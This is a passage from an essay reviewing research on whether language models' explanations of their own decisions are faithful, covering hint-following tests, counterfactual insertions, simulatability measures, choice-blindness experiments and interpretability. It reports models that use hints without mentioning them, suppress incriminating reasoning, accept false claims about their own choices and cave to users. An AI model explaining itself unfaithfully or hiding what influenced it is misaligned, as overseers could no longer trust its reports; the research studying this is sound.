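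None of these experiments removes a selfish reason for doing right, like the shopkeeper's, and then compares what people do with what they say. A researcher could do this by sending a child into 200 shops, with a witness present in 100 of them, chosen at random. Suppose 90 of the 100 shopkeepers charge the fair price when there is a witness, and only 60 of the 100 do when there isn't. If witnesses never make anyone less honest, about 30 of the 90 charged the fair price because someone was watching. If all 90 said they did it only because it was right, about a third of them would be wrong, but the researcher couldn't tell which ones.

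## Checking a model's stated reason by changing the case

The researcher who sends a child into 200 shops can only compare shopkeepers who had a witness with others who did not. But she can give one language model both versions of a case, see whether its decision changes, and check whether its explanation mentions what made the difference. Researchers have run counterfactual tests like this on many thousands of questions. The results depend a lot on how they change the questions and what they count as a mention.

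### Adding one word

In a simple version of this test that Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, a researcher inserts a word into a question. If the model's decision changes but its explanation doesn't mention the word, the researcher counts the explanation as unfaithful.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, give two examples from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had to judge whether a short text supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In one example, a teacher warns her students about their behaviour in a museum, and the hypothesis is that she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. The model judged that the text left this open. When the researchers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", the model switched to "contradicts", explaining that telling students to be quiet contradicts the idea of their enjoying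 the trip exultantly. The explanation mentions the added word, so it passes the test.

In the other text, an older man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis was that the man is outdoors. The model gave a probability of 99.8% to the text leaving this open, because he might be sweeping indoors. When the researchers made the building "greyish", the model gave a probability of 93.8% to the text supporting the hypothesis, and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. But the man was sweeping the ground in the original text too. Without comparing the two versions, nobody would have had a reason to question the explanation, because it sounds sensible and few readers would have suspected the building's colour.

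Removing a factor is riskier than adding one. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) gives the example of deleting a person's race from a question but leaving the name. The model may infer the race from the name and give the same answer, and a researcher might then wrongly conclude that race made no difference. Replacing one race with another is safer, because the model can use the stated race.

### Hints that models follow without mentioning them

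Other tests give the model a hint about the answer. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) traces this approach to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues. Turpin's team added biasing features, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, to difficult reasoning problems. These features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

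Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models, which companies train to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they used multiple-choice questions from two standard academic tests and six types of hint. Young later used the same six types, telling the model, for example, that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, that the model chose it in an earlier conversation, or that someone obtained it by breaking into the answer key. Chen's team asked each question with and without the hint, kept the cases in which the hint influenced the answer, and counted how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

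Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a lack of space alone doesn't explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also studied training that made models exploit such hints more often, but the models still mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

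Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it had switched their answer. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key most often (79.4%) and their own supposed earlier answer least often (35.5%). DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that DeepSeek may have updated the model, and that he used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

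The definition affects the result even when the chains of thought are the same. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure first searched for certain phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and used a panel of models to judge only the remaining cases. It put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint, the first procedure gave 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%. A model might write that the professor prefers B and that it will work out the answer for itself, then arrive at B. Its chain of thought would mention the professor without acknowledging that the professor's preference affected the answer. A shopkeeper could likewise mention seeing a neighbour in the doorway but claim never to think about such things.

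Young also compared the chains of thought with the final answers that users see. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to suggest that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A more innocent explanation is that the prompt asked the model to choose an option, and an exam answer doesn't normally explain how it was reached. Either way, a user who sees only such an answer doesn't learn about the hint.

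OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. It stresses the need for ways of auditing models besides reading their chains of thought.

### Correlating influence with mention

A model could get a perfect mention rate by repeating the whole question in every explanation, but its explanations would not show which factors mattered. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) therefore argues that a useful explanation must also leave out what had no effect, and proposes measuring the correlation between influence and mention. The original version measures influence by the size of the shift in the model's probabilities. Siegel and colleagues simplified the method to two yes-or-no questions: did the insertion change the decision, and did the explanation mention it?

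Suppose a researcher makes 100 insertions and 40 of them change the model's decision. The model's explanation mentions the insertion in 30 of those 40 cases and in 30 of the 60 where the decision stayed the same.

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Decision unchanged | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

To get the correlation, she multiplies the two counts where influence and mention agree (30 × 30), subtracts the product of the two where they disagree (10 × 30), and divides by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

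(30 × 30 − 10 × 30) / √(40 × 60 × 60 × 40) = 600 / 2,400 = 0.25

A model that mentioned every insertion that mattered and no others would score 1. One that mentioned 60% of insertions at random would, on average, mention 24 of the 40 that mattered and 36 of the 60 that didn't, and would score 0. The model in the table mentions 75% of the insertions that mattered, but also half of those that didn't.

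Some ways of scoring the same table give much higher scores. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes one that counts a failure only when the decision changes and the explanation leaves out the reason. This model has 10 such failures in 100 cases, so it would score 90%. If decisions rarely changed, almost any model would score close to 100%, regardless of its explanations.

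The correlation has a weakness too, because it depends on how many insertions change the model's decision. Suppose the same model is given 1,000 insertions, of which only 40 change its decision. It still mentions 75% of those that do and half of those that don't, but the correlation falls from 0.25 to about 0.10 because the researcher chose different insertions. This is a problem in practice, since Siegel and colleagues found that random insertions rarely change a decision.

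They therefore propose another measure, which combines the two mention rates (75% and 50% here) regardless of how many insertions fall in each group. It runs from 0.5 for a model that mentions factors at random to 1 for a perfect one, and the model in the example would score 0.625 in both cases. Across 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters, larger and more capable models did better on all of the paper's measures.

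### Predicting the answer to a changed case

Counting mentions shows whether an explanation includes a factor, but not whether it describes the factor's role correctly. A model's explanation might list a patient's age as lowering the risk of heart disease when the model treats age as raising it. Another test is whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. *Self-CTRL* (2026) illustrates this with the explanation "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". That would be a foolish policy, but if the explanation is accurate, a reader can predict when the model will refuse too much or too little.

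This suits the search for a model's maxim in the thin sense. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns the idea into a measure called normalized simulatability gain. A second model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer and a slightly changed question. It predicts the first model's answer to the changed question twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The gain is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

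If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. This is a net figure, so out of 100 predictions, the explanations might have corrected 12 and made 3 others wrong.

The predictor has to guess the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which uses a similar set-up, warns its predictor not to assume that the model will answer even simple questions correctly.

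The changed question also has to be close enough to the original for the explanation to apply to it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes an example from earlier work, in which a model says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1. Someone then has to predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. They may understand the explanation and still fail, because they don't know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. To avoid this, the researchers drew their changed cases from real datasets and allowed at most two features to differ, such as a patient's age and blood pressure.

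They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Most of the tasks were predictions about people, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. Five models acted as predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. These gains correspond to rises in accuracy of only 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

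The average gain from explanations was largest on the diabetes questions (42.8%) and smallest on the Moral Machine dilemmas (6.0%). For some models on some datasets, the researchers detected no gain or found that explanations made the predictions worse. The dilemmas are closest to Kant's question, so the low figure there is discouraging. It could mean that the models misreported their principles, but it could also mean that their choices were too erratic for any stated principle to predict.

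*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped human participants, as well as models, predict a model's answers, though the size of the effect depended on how the researchers built the changed questions and on who made the predictions. Explanations also made readers less likely to assume that the model would repeat its first answer. Part of the benefit may therefore come from correcting that assumption, which almost any sensible explanation might do.

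### Comparing the model with an informed outsider

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* checks for this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. These substitutes helped predictors nearly as much. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was about 36% with the models' own explanations and about 32% with the substitutes. The advantage of a model's own explanations ranged from 1.7 points for Google's Gemma 3 family to 4.3 points for GPT-5.

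Nisbett and Wilson's standard is that a report should be more accurate than an informed observer's guess. The models barely meet it. Another well-informed model could have written most of what makes their explanations useful.

The researchers attribute the remaining advantage to privileged self-knowledge. Some of it could come from a model's access to its own chain of thought, but they point out that the Gemma 3 models write none and still show an advantage. The advantage is good evidence that a model's explanation carries information specific to that model, but weaker evidence that the model observes what it did. A model that considered the case afresh and wrote down what seemed important would tend to pick out the considerations that had influenced its answer, and would do so more often than an outsider with different tendencies.

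### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Some explanations can be very bad even when there is a gain on average. The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer, as GPT-5.2's did in the traffic dilemma. Among the models for which they report rates, the share of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model. GPT-5.2's rate was 7.7% and Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.4%.

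To find out which features were involved, the researchers compared how often explanations were highly misleading when a feature changed and when it stayed the same. In predictions of whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, misleading explanations were roughly one and a half times as common when the person's level of education changed. They were no more common when race, sex or age changed, even though developers train models not to discriminate and a model might learn to hide such influences. In predictions of whether breast cancer would return, radiation therapy was the feature most associated with misleading explanations. The degree of malignancy affected the models' decisions most but made no difference to how often their explanations were misleading.

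The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant factors, rather than concealing social bias. That is plausible for these tasks, but a feature can look harmless on this measure because it seldom affects the answer. The result would therefore be more reassuring with evidence that race and sex had influenced the answers and that the explanations had reported this influence.

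These findings may not extend to less structured questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. Five predictors, ranging from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8, did no better when they could read the ordinary explanations given by either of two Qwen models.

### Training a model to mention what mattered

Researchers who can score explanations can also train models to score higher. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded two fairly small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, for mentioning an inserted factor if and only if it had changed their decision.

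In their illustration, a model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and is asked whether Jordan wanted to be helpful or to take credit. It answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers then insert the word "secretly", and the answer changes to taking credit. In a fresh context, they show the model the changed question with its new answer and have it write 16 explanations. Each explanation that mentions "secretly" earns a reward. If the answer had stayed the same, the explanations that left the word out would have earned the reward instead. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded explanations more likely. Half of the insertions in the training data changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned them, or never did, would earn the reward only half the time.

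The researchers trained some versions on inserted random words like "secretly" and others on inserted hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." Before training, the correlation between influence and mention was close to zero. Afterwards, it was 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen on random words, and 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen on hints. In a balanced test, a model would score 0.66 if it mentioned 83 of every 100 insertions that mattered and 17 of every 100 that didn't.

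The models also did well on new sets of questions, with correlations of up to 0.691. They did much worse on a new type of insertion. Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training on random words, which corresponds to mentioning about 59 of every 100 hints that mattered and 41 of every 100 that didn't. Qwen showed no such transfer, and training on hints did not help either model with random words.

In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became fairly good at this, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552 for random words. But when asked to explain their decisions, they still often wrote that the word had made no difference. For hints, the paper reports the same two correlations for this training as for the training on explanations, so one pair may be a mistake.

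### Self-knowledge or a match to the test

A model might earn these rewards without learning anything about itself. Suppose someone gives the shopkeeper a coin whenever he mentions the neighbour's presence and it affected his price, or doesn't mention it and it had no effect. After a few hundred coins, he may have become better at noticing what affects his prices. Or he may have learned that witnesses usually affect the price when the goods are expensive and the customer is a stranger, and mention the neighbour in those cases. Anyone could learn that rule by watching shopkeepers.

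Jordan's case can't distinguish between these, because any reader can guess that "secretly" suggests a bad motive. The greyish building would be a better test. If a model mentioned the colour when it had swayed the decision and left it out otherwise, the model would be reporting something an outsider could hardly guess. Researchers could also train a second model on the first one's record and see whether it predicts which insertions are influential as well as the first does.

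The models did well on new sets of questions, which counts against simple memorisation. They transferred poorly between types of insertion, which suggests that most of what they learned was specific to the type they trained on. Cheah and colleagues see Llama's 0.178 as a sign that it learned something more abstract, since a habit of mentioning adverbs would not lead a model to mention a teacher's opinion. But this is a small effect in one of two models.

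The reward also relies on a list of the insertions that mattered, which the researchers made before training and never updated, although training can change a model's decisions. They acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from decisions shifting to fit the old list. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final scores use the trained model's decisions or the original model's. If they use the original's, a model could score well by describing how it made decisions before training.

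*Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers stronger evidence for self-knowledge. Researchers trained models to predict how their own answers would change in altered cases. The models' behaviour drifted during training, but the training answers stayed fixed and still described the old behaviour. A model that had only learned those answers would have kept describing its old behaviour too, but the models' descriptions fitted their new behaviour better than the training answers did. The models may not be observing themselves, because a change in a model's parameters may alter both its behaviour and its descriptions. Either way, a description that changes to match the behaviour is useful evidence about a maxim.

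Training can also make explanations worse. In *Would this change your answer?*, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones. The models confidently made specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour, and many of these were wrong. Perhaps these claims led strong predictors to abandon good guesses, which weak predictors had fewer of.

### Random variation and sensitivity to wording

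Some critics doubt that changing the case can show much about explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues call models' explanations of themselves "highly plausible, questionably faithful", and also object to the usual tests. Because answers vary from run to run, a changed answer may have nothing to do with the inserted factor. A model's answer can also change because of details that no reader would think important, such as a missing comma, an extra space or a capital letter.

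Suppose a hint switches a model's answer on 30 of 100 questions, and in a control experiment a neutral sentence of the same length switches 8 answers to the same options. Then about 8 of the 30 switches probably weren't caused by what the hint said. If the model's chain of thought mentions the hint in the other 22 cases, the usual test rates it faithful in 22 of 30 cases, or 73%, though it may have mentioned the hint every time its content mattered. Researchers could correct for this by rerunning the unchanged questions and trying some neutral insertions.

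The greyish building raises the same doubt. Perhaps any extra word in that place would have changed the answer, and the colour had no special role. The model's explanation that the sweeping settled the matter would still be wrong, but adding "because the building was greyish" wouldn't have corrected it. An oddity like this is a local cause, like the position of the stockings, and reveals little about the principle on which a model acts.

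*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* quantifies the random variation by using repeated runs of two models to calculate the gain for an ideal predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, the ideal predictor's gain was 77.8% and the measured gain was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for about 22 points of the shortfall from a perfect score and leaves about 42 unexplained. For gemma-3-27B-it, randomness accounts for only 9 points and leaves 56. Some of the remainder may come from predictors that failed to draw the right conclusions from good explanations.

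Herrewijnen and colleagues also object to tests that delete words from the input. Models sometimes still classify a text as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling, apparently relying on what they learned in training. Unnatural inputs can make a model refuse to answer, and artificially written ones can contain patterns that a model exploits to pass the test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids some of these problems by drawing its changed cases from real data, but this approach limits researchers to the changes their data contain.

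Because each measure has blind spots, some researchers now test the measures themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes a framework for checking how reliable measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness are, and argues that no single measure is enough for every task.

### When a rationale counts as an explanation

Wang raises the more basic objection that a system can predict decisions without identifying what produces them, and can write convincing reasons for decisions that those reasons did not produce. Wang argues that a system that does both deserves credit for its predictions and rationales, but not for explaining decisions. Even a rationale that improves predictions need not describe what produced the decision.

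Wang is writing about human decisions, but the objection also applies to models that explain themselves. Suppose the shopkeeper says he charges fair prices because he is honest, when in fact he does so to protect his reputation. His neighbour had expected him to cheat, but after hearing his explanation she predicts fair prices. She is right every day, because there is always someone else in the shop who might notice him cheating. His explanation has improved her predictions even though it is false. A high simulatability gain can mislead in the same way if the stated principle and other possible explanations predict the same behaviour in most of the changed cases.

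Wang asks anyone who claims to explain a decision to show that their evidence would look different if the account were merely a good rationalisation. The comparison with outside models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* partly meets this demand, since an outside model's account of another model's answer can only be a rationalisation. By that comparison, only the last 1.7 to 4.3 points of the gain are evidence of more than rationalisation.

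That may be too strict a way to look for a maxim in the thin sense. An explanation has identified the maxim if it states a principle that correctly predicts the model's choices in cases where the main rival principles predict something else, even if an outsider could have written the explanation. This would not show that the model found the principle by introspection. Wang also wants such claims limited to the tasks researchers have tested. A high gain on the diabetes questions supports trusting a model's explanations of similar diagnoses, but not its explanations of moral choices, where the average gain in the same study was 6%.

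## Finding out what a model's report draws on

A language model might explain its answer by drawing on whatever produced that answer. It might also reread the question and the answer and think of a reason that would connect them. If it only rereads, anyone with the same text could have written the explanation, even though it is in the first person.

Suppose the neighbour waits a week before asking the shopkeeper why he charged the child fourpence. He may remember what he was thinking, or he may look in his ledger, see that he charged the usual price, and say that he treats all his customers alike. She could find out which he is doing by secretly changing the entry to sixpence before she asks. If he then explains why he charged the child more than usual, he is relying on the ledger.

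### Telling people and models that they made the other choice

Wu tried something like this on 50 people who were comparing chatbot answers online. AI companies collect such comparisons to train models to give the answers people prefer. Each participant read 20 pairs of answers and picked the better one. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice, and asked for a reason. The answer they had picked was no longer on the screen, so they could notice the switch only by remembering it.

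Participants missed 91% of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant, choosing between two answers about why people call Lucifer the "morning star", picked the one that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with the Devil. The rejected answer, which was then switched in, claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant called this answer specific and accurate, and cited its remark about brightness, which the chosen answer did not contain.

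The figure of 91% probably overstates how many people were fooled. Wu counted a switch as noticed only if the participant wrote that the answer on the page was the wrong one. In a questionnaire at the end, nine participants who hadn't objected to any switch described what had happened. Wu points out that this makes no difference to a company that collects only the choices and reasons, but it matters here because someone who suspects a switch and writes a reason anyway may not believe the reason. Some other participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, as some had in the experiment with photographs.

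Wu then gave 15 language models 200 pairs of answers. Each model picked an answer and justified its choice. In the next message, Wu congratulated the model on preferring the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

A model that accepted the claim could sound much like the participant who praised the wrong answer about Lucifer. In a pilot study, DeepSeek-V3 first criticised one of two answers as "unhelpful and repetitive". After the false congratulation, it praised the same answer for directly addressing what the user asked. But this was the only one of 100 pairs on which it missed the mistake.

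Most of the models did far better than the people, but they had an advantage because their first choice and their justification for it were still in the conversation. They could notice the mistake by reading, as could anyone seeing the conversation for the first time.

To find out how much the models relied on their written justifications, Wu repeated the test but left only the letter of the chosen answer in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claim rose from 1.5% of trials to 51.7%. Acceptance also rose significantly in three other models and fell in one. Six models almost never accepted the claim, with or without the justification.

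DeepSeek-R1 had evidently been relying on the text of its justification. This was the justification it had given the user, because Wu had already removed the chain of thought that the model writes before answering. In the exchanges Wu prints, the justification comes after the choice, so DeepSeek-R1 may have been using a post-hoc explanation of its choice to defend it.

Wu concludes that some models check such a claim against the wording of what they wrote, while others reread the two answers. Neither would be self-monitoring in the sense of keeping track of what produced the choice. But the experiment can't show that a model lacks self-monitoring, because the letter of the chosen answer stayed in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 could have caught the mistake by comparing the letters, but in half of the trials it did not. It may have taken the congratulation as a request to argue for the other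 answer, regardless of what it could recall about its choice. The six models that were almost never fooled may have just read the letter.

Models do go along with users readily. In another condition, the message correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, but added that the other one was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models that Wu could fairly compare, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. A model that gives in has changed its verdict, not misreported its earlier one. Still, an investigator who suggests a motive when asking about it may only be measuring how agreeable the model is. If she asks GPT-5.2, "So you kept the car on course because you object to active measures?", a yes is weak evidence that this was its motive.

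Wu also reports that models accepted the false claim more often when their original preference was weak. But Wu classed a preference as strong if it matched a human annotator's choice and weak if it didn't. A model can disagree with an annotator and still be quite sure of its choice, so the result is better evidence about unusual preferences than about weak ones.

### Choices that exist only once the model reports them

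When the neighbour asks the shopkeeper to think of a secret number, he holds something in his head that she cannot see. Because a language model's parameters stay fixed, two conversations with exactly the same text leave it in the same internal state. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses this to test whether a model that claims to have made a secret choice actually made one.

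In one experiment, a researcher showed two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options. The prompt told them to choose one secretly and reply only with the word "DONE". The software inserted that reply instead of having the models generate it, so every run contained the same text. When the researcher then asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across the ten.

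The model's state was the same in every run until the question, yet the answers differed. So one run could not have contained a secret 7 while another contained a secret 3. The difference arose when the software picked each answer at random, according to the model's probabilities. An answer of "7" is therefore a number picked at that point, even though it is presented as one picked earlier.

The models did much better when there was a choice to report. Shkolnikov added a sentence to the prompt saying that the model's secret choice was option 8, and the model then gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When he asked for the value listed beside the option instead of its number, the models got it right in all 160 cases. In another version, he let the model pick an option at random and left its pick in the conversation. Its later answers matched that pick about 99% of the time.

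Explanations depended on the text in the same way. If the prompt stated both a choice and a reason, for example that the model had chosen option 8 because 8 is even, the model repeated that reason. If the text contained only a choice, the model explained whichever option appeared there. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for treating such an explanation as evidence that the reason existed before the choice.

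The planted sentence about option 8 recorded a choice the model had not made, yet the model reported that choice as its own. A report can therefore be consistent and confident just because the model is reading from one fixed sentence.

Shkolnikov uses this to reinterpret a study by Luo and colleagues, who repeatedly asked a model about its secret during a guessing game. The model's answers changed from one question to the next, which Luo and colleagues took to mean that its belief about the secret was drifting. Shkolnikov found similar changes when the models had no secret to keep, but almost none when the text contained the secret.

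His experiments cover only two models, and he did not let them write anything before "DONE". A model that had noted its choice in a chain of thought could have reported it later, as long as the note stayed in the text. The basic argument applies much more widely because it follows from how these models work.

It has less force against reports of maxims, though. Suppose a model swerves to save the women in 94 of 100 runs of the pedestrian dilemma. That tendency comes from the model's parameters and the wording of the dilemma, so unlike a secret 7, it exists before the model writes a word. The dilemma is still part of the text when the model later explains its answer, so whatever in its processing favoured the women can influence the explanation too. The model's internal state depends on the text, but it may contain much that a human reader would not find there. Shkolnikov himself says he is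 not arguing that models cannot contain anything like a belief.

If the model continued straight ahead in one of the other six runs only by chance, any reason it gave for making that choice instead of its usual one would be made up. The honest answer would be "It could have gone either way", but the result leaves the model no way to find that out except by considering how it tends to choose.

Chance can affect the report as well as the choice. In another experiment, Shkolnikov showed the models a short equipment log and asked simple questions about it, such as whether it contained more than five warnings. He measured how much probability they gave to "yes" and "no" before the software picked one. They usually gave the true answer more probability, but the software could still pick the false one in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, it picked the false answer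 about one time in five.

An investigator who asks a model for its reason only once may get an explanation to which the model assigned a low probability. Asking the same question many times reduces this problem. If 80 of 100 explanations of the same choice mention the women's sex, it would be a mistake to judge the model by one of the 20 that don't.

### Opposite answers from the same reasoning

The chain of thought seems a better place to look for the source of an answer, since the model writes it first and the answer can depend on it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, compared the reasoning that models wrote before giving opposite answers to the same factual question. Each question came with a document that gave a wrong answer. In one set-up, the model answered from memory before the user presented the document as a source they had found. In the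 other, the model had instructions to rely on its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors.

In 71 cases involving questions about obscure subjects, a model accepted the document's claim in one set-up and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata scored how similar the two pieces of reasoning were, on a measure where 1 means the same meaning. The average was 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions.

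In one case, the document described the Japanese man Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Both times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled that Seki was an amateur astronomer who helped discover a comet in 1965 and taught the guitar. It concluded once that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and once that the claim didn't fit what it had recalled. The same facts preceded both conclusions, but a reader who saw only one of these texts might think the facts about the comet had settled the matter.

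Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of this reasoning displays what the model knows and does not show why it decided as it did. But his comparison leaves out the phrases a model would use to identify the source it was relying on. Before measuring similarity, he removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" so that differences in phrasing would not affect the score. In Seki's case, the difference was how far Claude trusted the document, and a faithful explanation would only need to include that.

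He also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. On obscure subjects, they gave slightly higher ratings when they had known the answer before seeing the document, and the subject's fame did not explain this. This suggests that the ratings drew on something about the model itself. But the correlation was only 0.134, so knowing the answer accounted for about 2% of the variation in confidence. The ratings would be of little use for judging a single case.

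Three of the models also wrote internal reasoning, separate from the reasoning they gave the user. When a model reversed its answer, its internal reasoning changed more (a similarity score of 0.709) than its public reasoning did (0.787). Most of this difference came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. At least for that model, the reasoning written for users seems to leave out some of the differences in how it worked out its answers.

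### Looking inside

If two procedures always give the same result, changing the question or rereading the answer won't show which one a model used. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method, but Lindsey and colleagues traced a different one. Both would have given 95. An investigator could have tried other sums, and as long as the model got them right, its explanation would have seemed accurate.

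The explanation was also what any outsider would have guessed, because schools teach addition that way. The model could have written it from what it had learned about how people add, without any access to what it had just done. This is probably the clearest case of an explanation that drew on the wrong source, because the researchers could compare it with the actual calculation.

Models' explanations of their moral choices may be more accurate than their explanations of their arithmetic. People cannot say how their brains add 6 and 9 either, but they can often say why they wanted the answer. Similarly, a model might misdescribe how it does arithmetic and still be right that it gave an applicant a low score because of her exam results.

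Researchers can also implant a concept in a model's internal activity and test whether the model detects it. Wu cites a study of this kind by Lindsey, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, in which even the best models detected the implanted concepts only 20% of the time. Because the concept comes from the researchers' intervention, a model that identifies it can't have found it by rereading the conversation and must be getting the information from its own internal activity. A model would seldom name the right concept out of many by luck, so even a 20% success rate suggests some access to that activity.

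This low rate of detection would matter more when a model denies an influence than when it reports one. Suppose that sex influenced 100 of a model's choices and made no difference to another 100. The model reports the influence in 20 of the first hundred and one of the second, and denies it in the rest. Of its 21 reports, 20 would be correct, but 80 of its 179 denials would be false. The false-alarm rate is made up for the example, and influences that arise naturally may be easier or harder to detect than implanted ones. But if detection is anywhere near this poor, a model's statement that sex played no part in its decision is weak evidence.

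Ericsson and Simon's warning about what people leave out of their reports also applies to language models, but a model may fail to report an influence that is still present in its processing when it answers.

Investigators can also bypass a model's reports and examine its internal activity. Shkolnikov cites Collin Burns and colleagues, who recovered information about a model's knowledge this way. He also cites Mendozza and Søgaard, who found internal representations that respond to whether a statement is true, and who could affect a model's behaviour by changing its internal activity. He gives both as examples of evidence that can distinguish what a model already represented from what it only generated when asked.

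Such methods suggest a way to test a model's explanation in the pedestrian dilemma. An investigator would first look for internal activity that represents the pedestrians as women. Because a model can represent something without using it, she would then weaken that activity, without changing the text, and see whether the model stopped swerving to protect them. If it did, she would know that the representation had influenced the choice.

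She could then do the same while the model wrote its explanation. If the model had explained its choice by the women's sex, and stopped mentioning sex once she weakened the representation, that would be good evidence that the explanation drew on the same internal activity as the choice. If it went on writing about active measures whatever she did, the explanation must have come from somewhere else. She would still need to check, for instance by asking the model who was on the crossing, that the intervention had not simply damaged its ability to read the question.

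### From a cause to a reason

Even if this test succeeded, it would show only that a representation of the women's sex helped to cause the choice. It wouldn't show that their sex was the model's reason for the choice, because something can cause behaviour without being a reason for it in the agent's eyes. For example, a shopkeeper may be short with customers because he slept badly, without thinking that tiredness is a reason to be rude.

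Shkolnikov refers here to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who in 1963 distinguished a reason that merely makes an action look sensible from the reason for which someone performs it. He argued that the second kind must help cause the action. A prudent shopkeeper's honest explanation fails this condition, because fairness would make his price look sensible but didn't lead him to set it. The case of the sleepless shopkeeper shows that meeting the condition isn't enough.

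Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that we should not speak of models' reasons at all when explaining their outputs. He discusses methods for explaining how machine learning systems classify things when their workings are too complicated to follow. He considers two accounts of what it is to explain something by an agent's reasons, and thinks neither fits.

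On one view, a person's reasons are the mental states or dispositions that produce what they do, including an attitude that something counts in favour of doing it. Graff finds it unclear how the internal states of such a system could amount to an attitude of that kind. On the other view, explaining someone's reasons means showing what made the decision seem good from their own perspective. To do this, we have to assume that the decision-maker has concerns and beliefs we can recognise. Graff thinks these systems, and the methods that explain them, do not meet those conditions. He would rather call the explanations causal, because talk of reasons may lead people to expect too much of a system and rely on it too heavily.

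Graff's argument bears directly on one part of a maxim, the incentive. An investigator may establish that a model spares women more often than men, and even which internal activity is responsible. If Graff is right, neither finding shows that the model regards anything as a reason to spare women.

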